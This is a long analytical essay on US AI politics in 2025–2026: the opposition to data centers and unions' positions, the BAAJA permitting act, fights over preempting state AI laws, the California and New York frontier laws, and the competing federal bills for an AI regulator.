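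President Trump nevertheless blamed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission when he signed four orders on nuclear power in May 2025, partly to supply electricity for AI data centers. He wanted to quadruple the country's nuclear capacity by 2050. Executive Order 14300 told the commission to decide on new reactors within eighteen months, cut staff and rewrite its regulations. It also told the commission to reconsider the assumption, close to Gofman and Tamplin's, that even a small dose of radiation carries some risk. The order reduced the commission's outside advisory committee on reactor safety to the minimum the law required. In the 1960s that committee had been the first to warn that molten fuel could break through the containment.

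In June 2025 Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, without accusing him of misconduct. When a gap in federal funding later stopped the NRC's normal work, the commission said it would continue only critical activities, including those the order had specified. The order set a November 2026 deadline for the final rules, and their effect on safety will take years to show. The NRC still has its legal powers in 2026, but the Supreme Court's June ruling on the Federal Trade Commission probably lets a president replace NRC commissioners at will.

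## The AI coalition and the fight over data centers

The scientists, neighbors and unions who fought over nuclear power in the 1970s were arguing about the same plants and could all take their complaints to one commission. The groups that object to AI in 2026 have no such commission. Of the things they object to, only data centers need a permit from the local planning board, which may be why so much of the political fight is about them.

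### What each partner wants

AI safety advocates want to stop or limit work on frontier models, the most capable AI systems. About 200 of them protested in San Francisco on March 21, 2026, in what Understanding AI called the largest AI safety protest in American history. Earlier ones had drawn closer to 25. The head organizer, Michaël Trazzi, campaigns for a conditional pause, in which a company promises to stop if all the others do. In September 2025 he spent two and a half weeks on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office to seek that promise. Four months later a journalist asked the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, whether he would advocate a pause that every company joined, and he answered "I think so". Trazzi said he wanted a request that people inside the companies could support, rather than the largest possible anti-AI protest. Persuading companies doesn't take big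 crowds, but passing a law would take votes that the safety advocates can't supply alone.

Unions mostly want limits on how employers use AI. The AFL-CIO, the federation of 65 unions that descends from Gompers's AFL, met in Minneapolis in June 2026. According to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*, delegates easily passed a resolution telling politicians to choose between Big Tech and working people. Speakers attacked digital replicas of performers and "bossware", software that employers use to monitor staff. Bomey (2026) reported in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* that the federation is also asking state legislatures to stop the use of AI to spy on workers or to make health care decisions without human oversight. The Teamsters want a human "safety operator" in every robotaxi and self-driving truck.

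Some unions have already won limits on AI through contracts. After the Hollywood strikes of 2023, studios could not use generative AI to replace writers, and actors gained control over digital copies of themselves. But such rules are hard to turn into a national program. Brian Merchant, who writes a newsletter on labor and technology, told Understanding AI in the spring that he doubted the head of the AFL-CIO could say clearly what the federation wanted from AI policy.

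Local opponents want the data center built somewhere else or not built at all. In September 2025, hundreds of people came to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, to oppose a billion-dollar project. The township has about 8,000 residents, and its planning meetings normally drew three people. More than a hundred people spoke against the project, and the meeting ran past two in the morning. Almost two-thirds of the speakers mentioned water, and others talked about the loss of the countryside. The township banned new data centers for six months, and the backers later withdrew the project.

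The Stop Data Centers Coalition, which started in June 2026, is trying to join such campaigns into a national one. Its demand is "No New Data Centers!" Food & Water Watch's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech's AI Data Centers* (2026), the coalition's own account, counts more than 500 supporting organizations, including health, faith, environmental and labor groups, with members in every state. Their complaints are about electricity rates, water and the climate.

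Each partner could get what it wants without helping the others. An actor can win control of her digital double while the companies keep training more powerful models, and Howell can be rid of its data center if the developer builds in the next county.

### The March declaration and the moratorium bill

On March 4, 2026, a much wider set of groups published a joint declaration on AI. AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) lists among the signers the conservative media figures Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Christian and interfaith organizations, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Ralph Nader, who sued in 1973 to shut down twenty nuclear plants, also signed. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organization, helped coordinate the project. Its 2023 open letter had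 asked laboratories to pause training their most advanced systems for six months.

The declaration groups its 34 principles under five headings: human control of AI, the danger of a few companies holding too much power, the effect on human experience, personal liberty, and holding companies responsible for harm. Its demands include a ban on legal personhood for AI systems, labels on AI-generated content, and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told AFP that companies were in a "race to replace" people. That phrase can refer to people losing their jobs or losing control of the planet, so it suits both unions and safety advocates.

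None of the declaration's five headings is about data centers, the subject on which the unions disagree most. The signers gave up very little by signing. The teachers' union, for instance, has a partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers to use AI. The declaration shows that these groups are willing to associate publicly, but none of them has yet had to accept a clause it disliked, as Reagan's supporters did in January 1887.

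Three weeks later Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York proposed a more concrete measure, a bill to ban the construction of data centers "until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation". Understanding AI explained that local opponents would get their ban immediately, while safety advocates, unions and child-safety groups would get a bargaining tool, because the companies could not build again until Congress had passed an AI law. The Stop Data Centers Coalition has made the bill its main request to Congress.

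The bill is unlikely to pass, and it also has a weakness as a bargain, because the neighbors would keep their ban only until the other partners got their law. Once Congress passed an AI law that satisfied the unions and the safety advocates, construction could start again, and the people of Howell would be back at the planning board. The partners would probably disagree about when to lift the ban, and those who wanted to keep it would have a reason to oppose any proposed AI law.

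### Frictions, and the case for and against an alliance

Press reports most often cite water as the reason for local opposition to data centers. Understanding AI argues that this is a poor reason, since data centers use little water compared with factories, farms or leisure, and some safety advocates agree. Electricity is a better complaint, because utilities sometimes pass the cost of new equipment on to all their customers. The dispute about water matters because safety advocates depend heavily on their technical credibility, which a group would damage by repeating a claim it thought false. Technical credibility made the Union of Concerned Scientists effective in the 1970s.

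On the labor side, the difficulty is talk of extinction. Merchant said Sanders's remarks about it were "alienating among certain people on the labor left". Some people on the labor left believe the companies exaggerate how fast AI is improving, while safety advocates are worried mainly because it is improving so fast. A union that calls AI overhyped contradicts safety advocates' main argument, even if both want the same companies regulated.

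These differences have spoiled at least one joint event for a participant. The safety group Pause AI and the left-leaning group Pull the Plug held a protest together in Britain in February 2026. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who believes that AI could wipe out humanity, attended and found "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing". He did not object to allies in principle but did not feel that these ones were cooperating with him.

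The two camps have also backed rival candidates in Democratic primaries. In North Carolina, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam against Representative Valerie Foushee, who won narrowly in March with support from a super PAC led by the safety advocate Brad Carson. In San Francisco, Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's best-known AI safety bill, ran for Congress against Saikat Chakrabarti, Ocasio-Cortez's former chief of staff. Neither contest was mainly about AI. Politicians who agree about AI still belong to different wings of the party and will often compete for the same seats.

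Understanding AI notes that safety advocates are few, and writers who favor an alliance argue that only allies can give them a mass movement. Some overlap already exists, since the actors' union endorsed Wiener's bill in 2024. Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union, argued in September 2026 that labor should unite against data centers because of the technology they make possible. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* suggests that the construction unions could join in without giving up the work. Companies under public attack need the unions' support, which could be offered in return for safety measures, job protection and a share of the profits.

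The argument against an alliance is that local opponents' goals are too narrow. Paresh Dave of *Wired* found that factories making servers and electrical gear for data centers faced almost no opposition. After a developer withdrew a project in Matthews, North Carolina, it proposed a similar one in Stokes County, a hundred miles north. Companies can also build abroad, and OpenAI has announced a very large data center in the United Arab Emirates. People who have protected their own town may stop attending meetings, and moving a data center doesn't help an office worker whose employer buys AI software.

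The second argument seems stronger to me as a prediction of what most local groups will do if left alone. It is weaker against the Stop Data Centers Coalition, whose organizers want a national ban because local victories move the data centers elsewhere. Coalitions have also worked with less agreement than this. Pennsylvania oilmen and Southern cotton districts had different complaints in 1887, but both could support a bill that restrained the railroads. The AI partners' only comparable bill is the moratorium, which a large part of organized labor opposes.

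### The construction unions and the AFL-CIO

The building trades, the construction unions whose members include electricians and plumbers, went through a similar fight over nuclear plants, but they have more at stake now. Excluding data centers, private spending on nonresidential construction was nearly 8 percent lower in June 2026 than a year earlier, according to Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* Spending on data centers reached a record $6.5 billion in July.

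*Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* (Levy, 2026) gives figures collected from unions. Data centers supply at least 40 percent of the hours that construction union members work around Columbus, Ohio, and at least half for the electricians' local in metropolitan Washington. A boilermakers' local in southwestern Pennsylvania took on no apprentices for four years while power plants closed, but was assembling a class of more than 200 at the time of the article.

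The companies have formalized their relationship with the construction unions. In March 2026 North America's Building Trades Unions, which represents 14 unions, announced a partnership with OpenAI to train construction workers. In April it announced a labor agreement for a data center campus that Oracle and OpenAI are building in Michigan. Google gave $10 million to a union-backed program for training electricians. By October the electricians' and plumbers' unions had formed a partnership with OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone to fight moratoriums on data center construction.

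These agreements work as side payments, meaning benefits that win a group's support or draw it away from its allies. The companies don't strictly need union labor, since only about a third of commercial construction uses it. But union members will speak for a project at a crowded council meeting when nobody else will. Unions lobbied against a statewide moratorium in Maine, against a proposal to make data centers supply their own energy in Illinois, and against ending a tax exemption in Virginia. Katie Muth, a Democratic state senator in Pennsylvania, said she had trouble finding support in her own party for a bill to regulate data centers because the unions were backing a weaker one.

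Mark McManus, who leads the plumbers' union, gives the best defense of this position. He said that if his members refused the work, "the data centers would still be getting built". He is probably right about a boycott by one union, but his argument is less convincing about lobbying for a moratorium, which would stop nonunion builders too.

The AFL-CIO has to hold both sides together. Its leaders call for strong rules on AI at work, but Chrissy Lynch, who heads its Massachusetts branch, told Axios that she did not support the Sanders moratorium and that "we can build data centers responsibly". Randi Weingarten of the teachers' union appeared at the event where Sanders unveiled his bill, then said over the summer that her union did not support a national moratorium. Mills Rodrigo concludes that labor cannot use public anger about data centers unless its unions reach an agreement or the rest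 defy some of the most powerful ones. But the split over construction may not prevent unions from supporting an AI law that leaves data centers out, because the building trades have no obvious reason to fight a rule against bossware.

### Moratoriums and the November votes

Public opinion turned against data centers unusually quickly. In polls by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg center, opposition to a local data center rose from 49 percent in March 2026 to 61 percent in July. The energy news site Heatmap found 75 percent opposed in August and 71 percent in October, compared with 42 percent a year earlier.

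State politicians followed. Maine's legislature was the first to pass a statewide moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. In July Governor Kathy Hochul of New York imposed the first statewide moratorium to take effect. Weeks later Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, who had long recruited data centers, paused new connections to the grid until the state completed an audit. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania had celebrated a $20 billion investment with Amazon's executives, but he signed an order that he advertised as the strictest limits in the country.

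*BAAJA, data centers, and (un)affordability* (Kircher and Cha, 2026) cites a CNBC count in which voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures on November 3. Most of these votes were about places where people were already fighting over data centers, so the count overstates how one-sided national opinion is. Polls are better evidence of national opinion, and they also show a large majority against data centers. But neither the measures nor the polls show what voters think about frontier models, since someone who opposes a data center may still use a chatbot.

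Heatmap counted more than 25 data center projects, worth over $50 billion, that companies canceled in 2025 after local opposition. About 40 percent of the projects that met sustained opposition were canceled. Local groups have cost the industry more than any other partner in the coalition has, which explains why the others want them as allies.

### The permitting Act

Less than a month after those votes, Congress made it easier to power data centers. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), a law of nearly 500 pages, covers permits for energy, transport and industrial projects. Four senators, two from each party, introduced it in September. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 on November 19, with 15 Democrats in favor, and the House passed it 249 to 176 on December 1, with 46 Democrats in favor. President Trump signed it on December 3 (The White House, *Congressional Bill H.R.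 2347 Signed into Law*, 2026).

Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, describes power as the biggest obstacle to getting AI infrastructure running. The Act speeds up permits for transmission lines, gas pipelines, power plants and solar farms, and makes it harder for a president to cancel permits already granted. It also narrows environmental reviews, including those under the National Environmental Policy Act, the law opponents of Calvert Cliffs used in 1971. The deadline for suing over an energy project has dropped from five years to 150 days, according to Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026). Local groups often have to raise money and find a lawyer before they can sue, so the shorter deadline will probably hurt them more than it hurts national organizations.

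In return, the Act directs federal regulators to make large data centers cover the cost of their electricity and of the grid upgrades they need. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a utility's customers pay $100 million a year for its high-voltage lines. A new data center will use a fifth of the power, and the utility must spend another $50 million a year on lines to serve it. If everyone pays in proportion to use, the data center pays a fifth of the $150 million, or $30 million, and the other customers pay $120 million. If the data center has to cover the $50 million itself, the others still pay $100 million, and anything it contributes to the older lines lowers their bills.

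*Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that utilities could collect $55 billion in transmission costs from data centers under the Act, $35 billion more than under current policy. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) gives the period as ten years. Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, one of the sponsors, used these figures to argue that the Act would "make data centers pay their fair share".

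Kircher and Cha, two academics who opposed the bill, think the protection is weak. Transmission accounts for only about 15 percent of a retail electricity bill, and the Act's measures for the rest are mostly voluntary for states. The Act does nothing for customers whose natural gas costs more because of data center demand. A developer can also avoid the charge by building its own gas turbines. Two research groups, Resources for the Future and Rhodium, estimate that the whole Act will cut household electricity bills by $3 to $6 a month, but not for several years.

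Environmental groups split over the bill, and few of them were arguing mainly about AI. Wind and solar farms need new lines to carry power from remote places to cities, so supporters expected clean energy to gain the most. The American Clean Power Association, the clean energy trade group, welcomed the Act, and Evergreen Action, a climate group, defended it in *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026). The Sierra Club, the National Wildlife Federation and Earthjustice's political arm opposed it because it also helped gas pipelines and weakened environmental reviews. They particularly disliked giving Trump faster permits for two years. In *Trump signs permitting bill into law*, Portuondo (2026) expects a fight between Trump and Senator Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island, a sponsor who wanted more renewable energy.

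Opponents of the permitting bill focused their campaign on data centers. Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) cites a leaked transcript showing that they planned this within hours of the bill's release. Some supporters answered that the bill would not help data centers at all. Heatmap disagrees, but it also denies that the bill was simply a gift to the industry.

### Did the payment rule detach anyone?

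The payment rule looks like a side payment to people who worry about their electricity bills. Both parties had been competing to offer them something. CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill* reports that in September a Senate Democrat blocked a House-passed bill on data centers' energy costs because it did not go far enough, and proposed an alternative. If the rule in the Act worked as a side payment, some of these people, or the politicians who represent them, should have stopped fighting data centers or at least accepted faster permits.

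| Group | What it mainly wants | What the Act gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Households worried about bills | Data centers that pay their own costs | A charge on data centers for transmission, with other costs left mostly to the states |
| Neighbors of a planned site | No data center, or less noise and water use | Technical advice for local governments, and less time to sue over energy projects |
| Construction unions | More work | Faster permits |
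| Unions worried about replacement | Limits on how employers use AI | Nothing on this subject |
| AI safety advocates | Limits on frontier models | Nothing on this subject, and more power for training them |

The rule seems to have worked on some legislators. Many Democrats had just won elections by promising to protect people from higher bills, and the rule let them vote for the Act and say they had kept the promise. But it's hard to separate the rule's effect from that of everything else in the Act. Whitehouse wanted wind and solar power, and others may have wanted construction jobs. Democratic support also shrank while the rule stayed in the bill. No Dirty Data Center Deal, the opponents' campaign site, lists about 20 Democrats who voted to move the bill forward on November 16. Three days later, 15 voted for it. Some may always have meant to oppose the final version, and tribal rights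 and public land had become contentious. Groetzinger (2026), in *BAAJA backers admit permitting bill will speed data center construction*, reports that Oregon's two Democratic senators held up a key vote over data centers on public land.

Josh Hawley of Missouri, who had said in the spring that people at home were very worried about their electricity bills, was one of only two Republican senators to vote no. The organized opponents did not change their position either. Food & Water Watch campaigned against the Act, and protesters went to the Brooklyn office of Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, the day before the House voted.

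It is harder to say whether the rule will satisfy voters, because nobody has received any money yet. Even the full $35 billion, spread over ten years and about 130 million households, comes to a little over $2 a month per household, and businesses would get some of that, so people are unlikely to notice. The rule may still weaken the coalition by giving politicians an answer when voters complain about bills. Opponents of data centers would then have to rely more on objections to water use, noise and spoiled views.

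The rest of the coalition probably lost more than the people worried about electricity bills gained. The AI industry badly wanted faster permits, and the Sanders plan depended on withholding construction until Congress acted on jobs and safety. Congress instead gave the industry easier access to power in exchange for a grid charge. The construction unions had no reason to object, and the safety advocates had too few votes for Congress to make concessions to them.

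The payment also became less secure on the day Trump signed the Act. *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Senate passed a follow-up bill that would exempt data centers mainly providing internet access, telecommunications or related services. The sponsors had meant to add this change before the Senate voted on the Act. Earthjustice's lawyers warn that the exemption could cover cloud computing and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, although they say its effect is uncertain. The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent, so any one of the 33 senators who had voted against the Act could have stopped it by objecting. House leaders planned to vote in the week of December 7 under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, which is more than the 59 percent the Act received.

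## The campaigns over state AI laws and a federal AI regulator

The groups in the AI coalition disagree about data centers, but nearly all of them want the states to keep their power to regulate AI. Three times in 2025 and 2026, members of Congress tried to take away some of that power through preemption, in which a federal law cancels or blocks state laws on the same subject. Each attempt threatened laws that unions, child-safety groups and safety advocates had won or hoped to win. These groups could oppose preemption together without agreeing on what the state laws should require.

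Blocking a clause is also easier than creating a regulator, because opponents need to defeat the clause in only one committee or floor vote. To create a regulator, the same groups would have to agree on what it does, who runs it and which of them it serves first.

### The ten-year ban of 2025

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's budget bill with a clause that barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but the Byrd rule keeps out provisions that have little to do with money. Senate Republicans therefore made compliance with the ban a condition for receiving federal broadband grants, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* explains.

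State officials of both parties objected first. Forty attorneys general wrote to Congress that the ban would wipe out laws they used against deepfakes and AI-generated sexual images. About 260 state legislators, from all fifty states, signed their own letter, and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas led seventeen Republican governors in another. Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, wanted states to be free to restrict chatbots that befriend children. The Teamsters, who hoped to win their rule on human operators from state legislatures rather than Congress, called the ban a gift to technology companies. The AFL-CIO opposed the ban for similar reasons.

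Safety advocates such as Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out that the ban would remove state rules without replacing them with federal ones. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made much the same argument in the *New York Times* and said ten years was far too long for a technology changing this fast. Opponents of data centers had the least at stake, because the clause covered AI systems, not zoning.

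Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, was the decisive senator. Her state had recently protected musicians from AI copies of their voices. She negotiated a five-year version of the ban with its main sponsor, Ted Cruz of Texas, but abandoned it a day later. She and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, then moved to strike the ban, and the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 on July 1, 2025. Opposition to the ban was smaller than that vote suggests, since Cruz himself voted to strike it because it was going to lose without Blackburn.

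Republican leaders tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), and Congress again left the language out. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, a conservative Republican, complained that the plan would stop states from protecting children, artists, and the power and water supplies that data centers use, which are nearly all of the coalition's grievances. In December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws instead. An order can't cancel a state law by itself, though the administration can sue states and withhold some grants. Five House Democrats answered with a bill to repeal the order (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, *Beyer, Matsui, Lieu, Jacobs, McClain Delaney Introduce Legislation*).

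### The three-year freeze of June 2026

The attempt that followed the 2025 ban is a better test of how firmly the coalition would hold, because it offered opponents a lot and the ban had offered them nothing.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which was far better than earlier models at breaking into computer systems. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable change afterward among Trump's officials, who had spent months dismissing the security risks of AI and trying to preempt state safety laws. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would freeze state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

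In exchange, developers with revenue above $500 million a year would have to publish safety plans and hire licensed private auditors. The auditors would report to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing office in the Commerce Department. Rep. Trahan's office (2026) said the draft would raise CAISI's budget from $15 million a year to $100 million. For comparison, the Atomic Energy Commission's 1969 regulatory budget was roughly $80 million in today's dollars.

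The draft also included protections and job training money for workers. Employees of AI companies who reported violations would be protected from retaliation, with reinstatement and double back pay if a company punished them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that companies would have to disclose mass layoffs related to AI.

Unions and consumer groups objected anyway, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, a joint letter published by the advertising watchdog Check My Ads and signed by more than 130 organizations, granted that parts of the draft were worthwhile. But it said Congress could pass those "on their own merits, whenever it likes" and shouldn't have to give something up for them. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the large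 technology companies, worried about child safety and thought the draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum one, the Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. NetChoice, an industry group, disliked the draft for the opposite reason and warned that the audits could expose trade secrets.

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI opposed the draft even though it gave his group much of what it wanted. He praised its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but told Roll Call that "a national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts." He gave child safety and consumer protection, which are other groups' issues, as examples of what states did better. Bullock similarly called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI that anyone had proposed, but judged that its preemption would make it do more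 harm than good.

The sponsors scaled back their proposal in stages. On July 23 they introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, with four more members from both parties. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill kept the core of the draft, on frontier models, but dropped the whistleblower protections. The layoff disclosures and the training money were outside that core. The bill's preemption of state law was narrower, covering matters such as outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, but it had no end date. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) pointed out that state rules would lapse at once, while the private auditors meant to replace them would take years to appear.

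In November Trahan published a revised FRONTIER Act that leaves stronger state laws in place. Over eighteen months, proposed preemption had shrunk from ten years for nearly all state AI laws to three years for laws on model development, then to a permanent but narrow rule, then to nothing. Its opponents were only partly responsible, since the summer's AI incidents and the November elections also made preemption harder to defend. Dropping preemption removed the main thing the bill offered companies and Republicans, and Obernolte has not signed on to the new version.

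### What California and New York passed

Congress left states free to regulate AI, but the laws they have passed are fairly mild. In 2024 California's legislature approved a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and set up a Board of Frontier Models to oversee developers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025 he signed a replacement from the same sponsor, Scott Wiener. The new law, SB 53, creates no board and gives the state no power to stop a release. Large developers must publish their safety plans and follow them, report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office, and refrain from punishing employees who raise concerns. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

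New York softened its RAISE Act in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after getting agreement to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text closer to California's. The amended law requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and creates an office for frontier AI in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. When the law takes effect in January 2027, the office will be the closest thing the country has to a dedicated AI regulator.

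Illinois has since passed a law of the same type, SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws around transparency, safety plans and incident reporting. The laws give safety advocates information and employees of AI companies some protection, but they do nothing for truck drivers or people who live beside planned data centers. Still, Congress is borrowing from the states, as it did in 1887. The Great American AI Act's $500 million threshold and $1 million penalty were both in SB 53 first.

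### The three federal bills

By early December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals for a frontier AI regulator. Trahan released a summary of the revised FRONTIER Act on November 19 and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-CA), Don Beyer (D-VA) and Celeste Maloy (R-UT) published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, and they released a draft text on December 2. Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act at about the same time. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an issue of the newsletter Transformer.

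| | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act draft | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Schiff (Democrat) |
| Agency | New regulator in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department |
| Who tests models | Private verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Private verification organizations |
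| Federal safety standards | None that bind | Models must meet standards the government sets | A model needs approval before release |
| Power to block | Government can block dangerous models | Commerce Secretary can block a release, or halt a model in an emergency | No approval, no release |
| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain |

The choice of tester matters because a private verifier depends on the developer for its fee, and even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, the next contract might. The June draft also made auditors immune from claims over losses caused by models they had audited, so an auditor who missed a danger would have had little to fear from the victims. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology comments on a blueprint for federal rules and argues that, because only about five companies build frontier models,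 government testers might be faster than private assessors as well as more independent. The SAFE AI draft follows that logic, and resembles the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's practice of stationing inspectors at every plant. The draft's evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, as well as before release.

Unlike the other bills, SAFE would also let CAISI require a company to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs that go into a model, and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues interpret this as enough to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

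SAFE's weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the bill's other provisions wouldn't take effect for 18 months. The other two bills have a related problem, because they rely on verification organizations that mostly don't exist yet. ARI warned in July that a market of such organizations would take years to set up, and its warning applies to any bill that relies on them, whatever start date Congress sets.

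None of the bills proposes an independent commission. After the Supreme Court's June ruling, a president could probably dismiss commissioners anyway, but a regulator inside the Commerce Department starts out under the president's control. The July version of FRONTIER would also have let the Commerce Secretary alone appoint the new under secretary, without a Senate vote, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, pointed out. In 1974, by contrast, a Senate committee insisted on Senate confirmation for every member of the new nuclear commission.

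### What the bills offer the other partners

The sponsors present all three bills as frontier-model safety laws, and the benefits go mostly to safety advocates. The bills set no general limit on replacing or monitoring workers, and they give towns no say over data centers. SAFE's "meaningful human oversight" concerns how companies develop frontier models, though it resembles a union demand. It might protect AI researchers' jobs, but it would not protect workers such as claims adjusters.

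One clause could affect the neighbors indirectly. If CAISI can limit the inputs to frontier models, it can presumably limit computing power, and a company whose computing power is capped needs fewer data centers. But that effect would be several years away, and it would not help anyone in Howell Township find out whether a data center was coming.

The bills' treatment of state law may matter more to the other partners than anything else in them. Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), called her proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy said it left room for Utah to write its own safeguards. A union that wants a bossware law in Massachusetts loses nothing if SAFE passes. That gives it a reason not to oppose the bill, but not enough reason to spend members' time and money supporting it.

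Other groups endorsed July's FRONTIER Act. Capitol Releases carried praise from Fathom, whose chief executive wants a competitive market of independent verifiers, and from the Alliance for a Better Future. AVERI, a research group that promotes outside audits of AI companies, also supported it. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, liked the Secretary's power to suspend a model and the narrower preemption. ARI objected that developers would still decide whether to release a dangerous model. People who favor audits are useful allies for a regulator that depends on audits, but there are far fewer of them than members of the AFL-CIO.

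### Kolko's question for the AI companies

Kolko thought the railroads wanted federal regulation because they could not control competition on their own. The claim that companies wanted federal regulation fits the AI companies better than it fit the railroads of 1887. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier. They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to the office of Rep. Whitesides, a California Democrat. Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that the biggest companies were "clamoring for regulation".

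On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that the laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The Next Web reported that the measure would be how well a model predicts text. On December 4 Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate but argued that companies could easily game the measure.

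The plan looks like a railroad pool, and like a pool, a pact among AI laboratories would probably need government backing because each would worry that the others were cheating. But a shared limit on dangerous models could protect the public as well as the companies, a possibility Harbeson raised about railroad regulation in his 1967 critique of Kolko. The companies' support for limits therefore doesn't show whether the limits are good.

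Anthropic's draft bill shows more clearly what powers a company wants a regulator to have. Politico published it on October 16, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the terms. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. The bill would preempt some state laws.

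Anthropic did not invent the casualty figures, which also appear in California's SB 53 and the July bill text, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026). The important word is "imminent", whereas FRONTIER defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" one. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model would help a trained biologist make a dangerous virus, but that the work would take a year. The risk is clearly material but hard to call imminent, so the government might have to let the company release the model and hope to act later.

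Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model and might prevent stronger laws. Anthropic replied that the bill set out sensible policies it had openly advocated since June. According to The Next Web, Anthropic later said that the wording on state laws was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it.

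A company that asks for a law this way is trying to shape it, as the railroads did, but it may not have succeeded. Unlike Anthropic's draft, all three bills of late 2026 leave stronger state laws in place, and none has as narrow a provision on blocking. The companies' clearest influence may be on who does the testing, since FRONTIER and MONITOR both use private verifiers, as the draft did. But Trahan and Obernolte had chosen private auditors before the draft leaked.

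The AI industry also funded both sides of the election campaigns, which fits poorly with Kolko's idea of a unified business interest, although all of the industry's factions seem to want some federal law. Leading the Future, a group of political action committees that wants one national standard in place of state laws, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It announced that its first target would be Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, the rival network that Brad Carson helped to found. Carson also runs ARI, which criticizes the kind of preemption in Anthropic's draft. According to Transformer's analysis after the November elections, the industry's groups did badly and the pro-safety groups did well.

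### The Super Intelligence Force

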